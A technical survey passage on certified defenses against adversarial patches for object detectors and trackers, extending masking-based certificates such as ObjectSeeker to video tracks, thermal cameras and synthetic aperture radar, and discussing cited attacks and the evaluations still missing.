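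A first test of ObjectSeeker on overhead images would not need new flights or much computing time. Du and colleagues held back 5,078 test images, each 256 pixels wide, from a public collection of overhead car pictures. With lines 2 pixels apart, ObjectSeeker would need 509 runs per image, and the whole set would take about 40 minutes on eight graphics cards.

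## Video and tracking: from one certified frame to a certified track

Each certificate so far covers a single image, but cars and drones record video. A tracker links the detections of one object across frames into a track, which gives the object's position and speed. If the detector misses a truck in one frame, the tracker can keep the track going until the detector finds the truck again.

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual tracker design in self-driving systems. For each track, a Kalman filter (a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements) predicts where the object's box will be in the next frame. The tracker pairs predicted boxes with detected ones, usually by their overlap, and corrects each track with its new box. With commonly recommended settings, a tracker running at 30 frames a second starts a track after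 6 frames of detections and deletes it after 60 frames without one. *UAV-Based Intelligent Traffic Surveillance System* (2025) uses the same prediction step to follow vehicles through gaps in a drone's detections.

### Three certified frames out of five

Suppose a tracker keeps a track as long as the detector has found the object in at least 3 of the last 5 frames. Let c₁ to c₅ stand for the five frames, each equal to 1 if the truck has a certificate in that frame and 0 if not. The tracker gets enough detections under every attack in the threat model if

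c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅ ≥ 3

The proof uses the fact that a frame's certificate covers every image in A(x) for that frame, whatever the attacker does in the others. The attacker can move the patch or change its pattern between frames, and the detector will still find the truck in the three certified ones. Protecting the track through a whole video requires at least three certified frames in every run of five consecutive frames. Certifying 60% of frames on average is not enough if the uncertified ones are clustered.

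The detector also has to process each frame separately. Some video detectors save time by reusing features from an earlier frame (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022, *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*), so a patch in that frame could affect later ones. The clean frames also must not depend on the detector's output. This condition holds for recorded video, but a drone that turns toward its targets will film different frames if an attack changes what it detects.

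### Why certified recall does not multiply

Certified recall is an average over objects in separate images, and the same average can come from very different videos. The table uses ObjectSeeker's results on KITTI with the YOLOR detector, and assumes that video frames would have the same average. The last three columns give the share of five-frame runs with at least three certified frames. All figures are percentages.

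| Patch | Certified recall per frame | If frames were independent | If each object is certified always or never | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 82.3 | 95.8 | 82.3 | 70.5–100 |
| Close | 48.9 | 47.9 | 48.9 | 14.8–81.5 |
| Over | 10.3 | 0.9 | 10.3 | 0–17.2 |

The bottom of each range occurs when every failing run has two certified frames, and the top occurs when every passing run has exactly three, or as close to that as the average allows.

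Assuming that frames are certified independently overstates protection most when the tracker has a long memory. If one certified frame in 60 were enough to keep a track, 99.9% of tracks would be protected under this assumption, even against over-patches. If each object is instead certified in every frame or in none, the share is 10.3%.

The second figure is probably closer to the truth, because the causes of failure persist from frame to frame. A distant car that is smaller than the patch in one frame will still be smaller in the next. Tracking errors can persist too. *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations* (2020) describes an attack that computes one faint change, adds it to every later frame, and steers a tracker in a chosen direction for the whole video.

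However, a detector's results can differ between neighbouring frames. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave et al., 2019) tested three detectors on groups of video frames that look alike to people. The natural differences between these frames lowered mean AP by a median of 14 points. An evaluator therefore has to run the certification on every frame of a labelled video and count the tracks that pass from start to finish. No published work on certified detectors appears to report this count.

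### Boxes that a tracker can use

Even a certificate in every frame may not be enough to keep the track, because ObjectSeeker's usual certificate (T = 0) guarantees only that a box will overlap the object. Suppose a truck measures 300 by 150 pixels in a 1,000 by 600 image, and the tracker has predicted its position exactly and accepts boxes with an IoU of at least 0.3. Each box in the table would satisfy the certificate.

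| Detected box | IoU with the prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20×20 pixels on the rear bumper | 0.01 | Rejected |
| Whole image | 0.08 | Rejected |
| Rear third of the truck | 0.33 | Accepted, with its centre 100 pixels off |

Some trackers are stricter, such as the one in *Continuous Ground-Truth Construction and a Recovery Policy for Air--Water Robotic Tracking* (2026), which accepts a box only if its confidence, distance from the prediction, shift in position and change in size all pass separate tests. An oversized box would probably fail the size test.

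Accepting a misplaced box can do more harm than rejecting it, because the Kalman filter treats the shift as motion. Jia and colleagues exploit this with a patch that removes the real box and creates one of similar shape, shifted slightly in a chosen direction. The tracker matches the false box to the existing track, which gives the track a false velocity. When the real box returns, it may be too far from the prediction to match. The false track can then continue for 60 frames, and the real vehicle has no track until the detector has found it in 6 frames.

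On 20 driving clips, the attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average. With three frames it succeeded nearly every time, while attacks that only tried to fool the detector succeeded at most 25% of the time. An attack that only hides an object would have to work for 60 consecutive frames, which Jia and colleagues estimate requires a success rate above 98% per frame. The easier attack depends on a false box, and no detector certificate limits false boxes.

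ObjectSeeker's stricter certificate, which guarantees an IoU above 0.5 with the true box, helps with matching. The quantity 1 − IoU obeys the triangle inequality, so

IoU(predicted, detected) ≥ IoU(predicted, true) + IoU(true, detected) − 1

If the predicted box has an IoU of 0.8 with the true box, the certified box has an IoU above 0.3 with the prediction, and the tracker can accept it. But this certificate covers only far-patches, and a false box might match the prediction better. A certified box of the right size can be off by nearly a third of the truck's length and still have an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. If the attacker shifts it in the same direction over several frames, the prediction may drift until the next certified box no longer matches.

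A track certificate therefore needs a proof about the tracker as well as the detector. In *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion by testing a system that tracks vehicles in wide-area aerial images. The rest of the system compensated for some of the neural networks' errors, but it also added uncertainty that tests of the networks alone could not reveal.

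### Moving past a patch, and carrying one

Motion helps most when the patch stays still. Suppose a truck 8 metres long drives at 15 metres per second past a roadside panel, 20 metres from a camera with the 84° field of view used in the decal simulations. The truck is 284 pixels long and moves about 18 pixels per frame. For about 36 frames, a panel 96 pixels wide is too near the truck to count as a far-patch.

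If the truck has no certificate during that time, the 3-of-5 tracker may lose it. A tracker with a 60-frame memory can keep the track until certificates resume. Even if the truck brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it ends up only about 2 metres behind the prediction, with an IoU of 0.58. But the attacker also has 36 frames to divert the track with false boxes.

A panel attached to the truck moves with it, so the panel may narrow or disappear from view as the truck turns, leaving more clean surface for the detector. If a pattern covers the whole truck, turning exposes no clean surface.

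Per-frame certificates make little use of the fact that a panel stays in one place on the truck. They allow for a patch that could be on the bumper in one frame and on the cab in the next. A less cautious check would consider one panel position at a time and count the frames in which the detector is guaranteed to find the truck despite a panel there. The table shows a made-up example.

| Panel position | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 | Frames passed |
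|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | yes | no | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| Middle | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | 4 |
| Rear | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |

No frame is certified, because in each one the detector fails for some panel position. But a real panel has only one position on the truck, and whichever position that is, the detector finds the truck in at least three frames. ObjectSeeker's evaluation already checks patch positions one by one, so certifying the track this way would need no extra detector runs. The evaluator would have to know where each part of the truck appears in each frame, and add a margin for errors.

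A defender could also vary the masks from frame to frame. On the 27-pixel truck seen from above, a roof panel defeats the default masks when a line runs through the panel. If the defender cycled through three layouts, each shifted by a third of the line spacing, a line would cut the panel on a parked truck in at most two of any five frames. The best mask would sometimes leave only about a fifth of the truck visible, so the detector might still miss the truck.

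### 121 detector runs in 33 milliseconds

If one run of the detector takes 10 milliseconds, ObjectSeeker's 121 runs take 1.2 seconds, during which a camera recording 30 frames a second captures 36 more frames. With more processors, the system can defend more frames or shorten the delay.

| Arrangement | Frames defended | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1 in 37 | 1.2 seconds |
| 8 processors sharing each frame | 1 in 6 | 0.18 seconds |
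| 37 processors, each on a different frame | All | 1.2 seconds |
| 41 processors sharing each frame | All | 0.03 seconds |

The second row uses the 6.6-fold speedup measured with eight graphics cards. The last row assumes the work divides perfectly, so a real system would need more than 41. Giving each processor its own frame matches the camera's frame rate, but a car at 50 km/h still travels 17 metres before each result arrives.

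For live systems, Xiang and colleagues suggest defending only some frames. Under the 3-of-5 rule, the defense would have to run on at least three frames in every five. Running it on only three reduces the minimum from 37 processors to 22, but the object would then need a certificate in all three. With eight processors and a third of the default lines, the defense could process every second frame, which is too few because some runs of five would contain only two defended frames.

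A tracker could instead apply the rule to defended frames only. With one defended frame in six, it would need 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to collect three detections of a truck that has just come into view, plus the processing delay. Between defended frames, it has two options:

- **Ignore the undefended frames.** The attacker cannot use them, but the tracker receives no new information for a fifth of a second at a time. A pedestrian who steps into the road just after a defended frame stays undetected until the next one.
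- **Use the undefended frames.** The tracker reacts faster, but the attacker has five frames in a row to divert a track, and two or three are usually enough.

Choosing the defended frames at random would make it harder for an attacker to time a patch shown on a screen, but it would not help against a printed patch, which is in view all the time.

In *CertMask*, Lyu and colleagues mention that spreading repeated rounds of masks over successive frames could also save time. If ObjectSeeker processed three masked copies per frame, it would get through all 120 in 40 frames, or 1.3 seconds. If the truck and the patch hardly moved, the copy that reveals the truck would come up at least once in that time, which is often enough for a tracker with a 60-frame memory but not for the 3-of-5 rule. In a moving scene, the right mask might come up after the truck had crossed the line. *CertMask* contains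 no experiments or proof for video, and its conclusion lists certified defenses for video models as future work.

Defenses without a certificate can already run in real time. Themis, a system by Han and colleagues, looks for small regions that cause unusually strong activity in the network's first layer. It covers a suspect region and checks whether the detections change. Covering such regions in test images raised the detection rate for patched objects from 17.9% to 72.8%, and 97.4% of unpatched objects were still detected.

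Themis runs the full check only on selected key frames. For the frames in between, it estimates how the image has moved and shifts the suspect region to match. It raised mean AP under attack from 0.03 to 0.66, with processor changes that add 1.08% to the hardware. Han and colleagues report that the method also works against attackers who know about it, but a new attack might avoid producing the strong first-layer activity that Themis looks for. A patch that comes into view just after a key frame could also go unchecked until the next one.

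### Certificates for video and sequential decisions

Video classifiers assign one label to a clip, and the existing certificates for them do not cover patches. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) bounds how far an attacker must alter the apparent motion between frames to change the label. *Smooth-Reduce* (2022) certifies labels by classifying many noisy copies of a clip, but its certificates cover only small total changes. The "patches" in its full title are crops of the input, not adversarial patches.

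Only empirical defenses appear to exist for trackers. In *Robust Tracking against Adversarial Attacks*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2020) estimated a faint disturbance in each frame and subtracted it. They also found that an attack is stronger when it starts from the previous frame's disturbance. In *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to clean up images before they reach the tracker, and noted that research on defending trackers was still lacking.

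The closest certificate that does cover patches is *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which protects robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Like PatchCleanser, it masks the image twice. It accepts the movement the model chooses under one mask only if the model chooses a close movement after each second mask is added. An accepted movement is therefore close to one the model would choose without the patch.

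A whole run is certified only if every decision in it passes the check, and the patch may be in a different place at each decision. The check needs no true labels, so it works during the run, and the guarantee holds even though each movement changes the next camera image. The certificate guarantees that the robot completes its task only if we also assume that any series of movements this close to the patch-free ones would succeed.

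In simulation, one model completed 94% of tasks under patch attacks, all with a certificate. Another completed 83.5%, but only 61.75% with a certificate. On a real robot arm, a patch cut the success rate from 90% to 40%. The defense raised it to 60%, and three of only ten runs (30%) both succeeded and had a certificate.

Lu and colleagues used clean runs to set the tolerance for "close", at a level that may leave up to half of new clean runs uncertified. A looser tolerance would certify more runs but allow movements further from the patch-free ones. Computing time is also a constraint. With 64 masks, one of the settings they tested, the model has to run at least 66 times before a movement can be accepted. That delay is a problem for a tracker following traffic, which can't pause the way a robot arm can.

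## Thermal and radar images: whether a local change stays local

The masking and voting proofs require only that an attacker's object changes a limited set of pixels, so they do not depend on visible light. But thermal cameras can spread the change beyond that set, mainly when they adjust contrast, and radar can do so when it forms the image.

### Images of emitted heat

A thermal camera records infrared radiation that objects emit, usually at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. A surface at absolute temperature T emits power in proportion to εT⁴, where the emissivity ε runs from 0 for a perfect mirror to 1 for a perfect emitter. A surface with low emissivity emits less radiation and reflects more from its surroundings. At 30°C with ε = 0.5, in surroundings at 10°C, it appears as warm in the image as a perfect emitter at about 20°C.

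An attacker can change a thermal image by heating, cooling or insulating a surface, or by changing its emissivity. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (Wei, Yu and Huang, 2023) used insulating material and optimized the patch's shape and position. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of 24 cells whose emissivity can be switched electrically to suit the background. The *AdvDyn* attack succeeded 95.59% of the time on digital images of people. In physical tests, a fixed pattern succeeded 76.55% of the time on average, and switching patterns raised this to as much as 91.55%. A certificate for a single frame applies equally to fixed and switching patterns, because it covers any content in the patch.

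Defenses against thermal patches are empirical. *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (2023), presented as the first work on such defenses, trains a detector on images with random patches and teaches it to locate the patches. In *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), retraining on attacked images cut a patch's success rate from 86.21% to 28.16%. Re-optimizing the patch against the retrained detector raised the success rate to 36.89%.

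### One hot spot can change every pixel

Raw thermal images usually have 14 or 16 bits per pixel, but most scenes use only a small part of that range. The camera or later software therefore stretches the values to the usual 256 levels. The simplest method is

output = 255 × (raw − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Suppose a scene runs from 10°C to 40°C and contains a pedestrian at 34°C in front of a wall at 15°C. If raw values rise evenly with temperature, the pedestrian gets level 204 and the wall 43. When a lamp at 240°C comes into view, the levels drop to 27 and 6. The pedestrian almost disappears, even if the lamp is in a far corner of the image.

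*The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with one commercial heat lamp and three cameras. The lamp lowered a pedestrian's brightness by up to 91%, wherever the pedestrian stood. From a car moving at 40 km/h, three detectors missed the pedestrian every time with one camera and 43% to 78% of the time with another. Many automotive cameras use a more elaborate method, plateau equalization, but it behaves like the simple formula when the scene's temperatures vary widely. At one typical setting, it did so for 19% to 61% of images in three thermal datasets.

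As with automatic exposure, no mask applied after the stretch can undo this, so a certificate computed on stretched images does not apply. Bhupathiraju and colleagues changed the equalization to exclude suspiciously hot regions, which cut the loss of mean AP from 50% to 4%, but this defense has no proof.

Some systems ignore extreme values and stretch only the values between the 1st and 99th percentiles. *On RGB-TIR Stereo Calibration under Extreme Resolution Asymmetry* (2026) does this to suppress faulty pixels. But a patch covering more than 1% of the image can fill the top percentile and set the upper limit freely. A smaller patch can shift the limit only a little, so an evaluator could test the possible range. *LST-SLAM* (2026), a navigation system, also smooths these limits over time. If each frame keeps 90% of the previous limits, about a third of a hot spot's effect remains ten frames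 after it leaves the view. Certificates for tracks require the system to process each frame separately, so this smoothing would invalidate them.

### Fixed gain, or masks before the stretch

With a fixed gain, each output pixel depends only on its own raw value, so a local change stays local. *Thermal Chameleon* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) measured how different mappings affect detection on street scenes. The table gives mean AP in per cent for three detectors.

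| Mapping | Keeps changes local? | YOLOX | RetinaNet | Sparse R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera's automatic gain | No | 53.5 | 25.2 | 37.5 |
| Minimum to maximum | No | 50.8 | 22.3 | 37.9 |
| Fixed, full 14-bit range | Yes | 37.9 | 20.1 | 12.3 |
| Fixed, three sine waves of temperature | Yes | 53.3 | 29.1 | 41.6 |

A plain fixed gain greatly reduces accuracy because most scenes then occupy only a few levels. The last mapping converts each pixel to a temperature and passes it through three sine waves, so small temperature differences remain visible. It matches or beats automatic gain, and a patch still affects only its own pixels if the waves' periods don't depend on the image. Lee and colleagues' complete system scores even higher, but it weights the waves using averages over the whole image, so a patch can again affect every pixel.

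A defender can also keep automatic contrast by masking the raw image first and calculating the stretch from the unmasked pixels alone. If a mask hides the patch, the remaining raw values are the same with and without the attack, and so are the stretched copies. ObjectSeeker's proof then holds with the stretch counted as part of the detector. The same works for PatchCleanser and for voting over bands. PatchGuard runs its network once on the whole image, so it needs a fixed mapping.

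Both solutions require raw values, which automatic detection and tracking systems use, according to *A Survey on Infrared Image and Video Sets* (2022). But the cheaper cameras described in *Thermal Image Refinement with Depth Estimation using Recurrent Networks for Monocular ORB-SLAM3* (2026) remap brightness in every frame, and a defender who receives only the remapped images cannot undo the remapping.

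A strong heat source can also reflect inside the lens, so certifying raw values does not fully restore the proof. The reflection, or ghost, appears on the opposite side of the optical centre. In an image 640 pixels wide with its optical centre at column 320, a lamp at column 100 produces a ghost at column 540. PatchCleanser could pair each mask with its mirror image. This would keep the number of masks at 36, but each would hide up to twice the area.

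Calibration causes a different problem because many cameras periodically estimate a correction for each pixel from recent frames, so a hot object can leave a mark that lasts for minutes after it has gone. In the road tests, person-shaped marks caused false detections at least 91.8% of the time with the most susceptible camera. A hiding certificate would require masking every position the object occupied while the camera estimated the correction. Calibrating against a closed shutter keeps the scene out of the estimate, but Bhupathiraju and colleagues note that shutter-based methods perform poorly in changing scenes.

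### A radar reflector spreads into a cross

Synthetic aperture radar sends microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and records the echoes along its path. Software combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them, which gives a much sharper image than the real antenna could. This processing concentrates most of a reflector's signal in a few pixels. The rest forms sidelobes, fainter copies of the peak that are strongest along its row and column.

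Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulated a radar with pixels 0.3 metres wide and sidelobes 30 decibels below the peak. In brightness, that is 10^(−30/20), or 3.2% of the peak. Let a be a pixel's signal from the original scene and b the signal added by the reflector. Both are complex numbers, and the image shows the size of their sum. The change in brightness is at most the size of b:

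| |a + b| − |a| | ≤ |b|

For example, suppose a 128×128-pixel image has brightness from 0 to 1 and contains a reflector that peaks at 0.5, about the relative strength in Lemeire and colleagues' simulations. The peak fills about 3×3 pixels. The strongest sidelobes reach 0.016, or four levels on a 256-level scale, and fall below half a level about 26 pixels from the peak. A mask that hides everything above half a level is therefore a cross with arms 3 pixels wide and 53 pixels from end to end. It covers 309 pixels, or 1.9% of the image, whereas a square around it would cover 17%.

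If a 27×8-pixel truck with a reflector in its middle lines up with the image's rows, the cross-shaped mask leaves 56% of it visible, whereas the square one hides it completely. ObjectSeeker's pruning proof works with masks of any shape, but a separate cross for every pixel position would require 16,384 masked copies of the image. Widening the arms to 4 pixels lets each mask cover four positions, which cuts the number of copies to 4,096 but leaves only 43% of the truck visible.

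Even then, faint sidelobes remain outside the cross, causing a total change of about 0.01 in this example. A strict proof needs a second certificate showing that changes this small cannot alter the detector's output on the masked copy.

The threat model must also limit the reflector's strength, which an ordinary patch certificate doesn't do. Doubling the side length of a corner reflector makes it about four times as bright in the image. Its sidelobes then stay above half a level about four times as far out, and the cross can span the whole picture. If the software scales the image to its brightest pixel, a strong reflector also dims everything else, as a hot lamp does in a thermal image.

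### Moving targets appear in the wrong place

Radar locates objects along the flight path from the way their distance changes as the radar passes. A target's own movement toward or away from the radar therefore shifts it in the image by

displacement = distance to radar × target's speed toward radar / radar's speed

When a radar moving at 50 metres per second images a truck 5,000 metres away that is approaching at 1 metre per second, the truck appears 100 metres from its true position. A certificate can guarantee a box around the place where the truck appears in the image, but that box does not give the truck's true position.

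A moving reflector can likewise appear on top of a truck it never touches. The proof still holds if the masks cover every position in the image, but a limit on the physical distance between reflector and truck no longer helps. Changes in the reflector's speed cause more trouble because they smear it across the image, and the mask has to cover the whole smear. If its speed toward the radar varies by 0.1 metres per second while the radar gathers its echoes, the smear is 10 metres, or 33 pixels, which is longer than the truck.

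### Attacks and defenses for radar recognition

Lemeire and colleagues simulated corner reflectors on and around military vehicles in MSTAR, a radar dataset from the 1990s. They optimized the layout to work when the radar's viewing direction is unknown. Four reflectors changed the label in 69.1% of the images the classifier had labelled correctly, and eight did so in 82.2%. Four placed at random did so in only 7.4%, so the attack depends on the layout and not just on added bright spots. They state that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on such a system.

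Each reflector returns a strong echo over only a quarter of all horizontal directions, so the four-reflector attack usually produces one bright spot per image. A certificate against a single reflector could cover many of these images. With eight reflectors, at least two are visible from every direction.

*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) made classifiers more robust by training them on images with adversarial reflectors. Training on ordinary pixel attacks did not protect against reflectors. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) uses a classifier's uncertainty to detect adversarial reflectors. Neither method provides a patch certificate.

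The closest work to certification is Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*. They tested randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote. In theory, this can certify the label against any total change smaller than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is a proven lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.84, the limit is about 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that would roughly cover the faint sidelobes outside the cross. The reflector's peak can change a single pixel by 0.5, about 50 times the limit, so smoothing cannot replace the mask.

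It may not work well as a supplement either. Accuracy on unattacked MSTAR images fell from 99.45% at σ = 0.002 to 28.91% at σ = 0.01. Training the classifier on noisy images might reduce that loss.

Brignac and colleagues' own method replaces the noise with generated views of the vehicle from other angles. Under an attack with three reflectors, voting over ten views gave 85.63% accuracy, compared with 30.51% without a defense. Because every generated view depends on the whole attacked image, the reflectors can influence all ten votes, so the voting proofs for patches do not apply.

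### The missing certified tests

No published work appears to report certified accuracy or recall against patches on thermal or radar images, but results on small visible-light images suggest what to expect. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, one mask at the border of a 32-pixel image gave an error rate of about 3%, while a mask over the centre gave 50% to 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs was certified, because the mask could hide the digits. Training on masked images raised certified accuracy over all signs from 1.7% to 53.5%. A vehicle that occupies a few pixels in the middle of a radar image would probably need such training too.

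MSTAR is also a poor test of masking. For each vehicle class, all images show the same physical scene from different angles, so a classifier may recognize the ground instead of the vehicle. It could then give the right label even when a mask hides the whole vehicle, which would inflate certified accuracy. To check for this, an evaluator should cover the vehicle in every test image and confirm that accuracy falls to about 10%, the level of guessing among ten classes. Brignac and colleagues also used a sample of 500 images, 50 per class, so at a certified accuracy of 60%, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 percentage points overall and 14 for a single class.

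A thermal test would be easy to start because Lee and colleagues' main test set has 2,151 street images with raw values. At the speed measured for ObjectSeeker on images of similar size, 121 runs per image would take about four minutes for the whole set on eight graphics cards. The evaluator could compare certified recall when masks are applied before the stretch with certified recall under a fixed mapping. A separate camera test with hot and cold panels would show how far the panels' effects spread in the raw values.

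For radar, the evaluator would need cross-shaped masks, a stated limit on reflector strength, and training and test images from different sites. The first tests could use simulated reflectors, but only a flight over real ones would show whether the sidelobes stay within the assumed cross.
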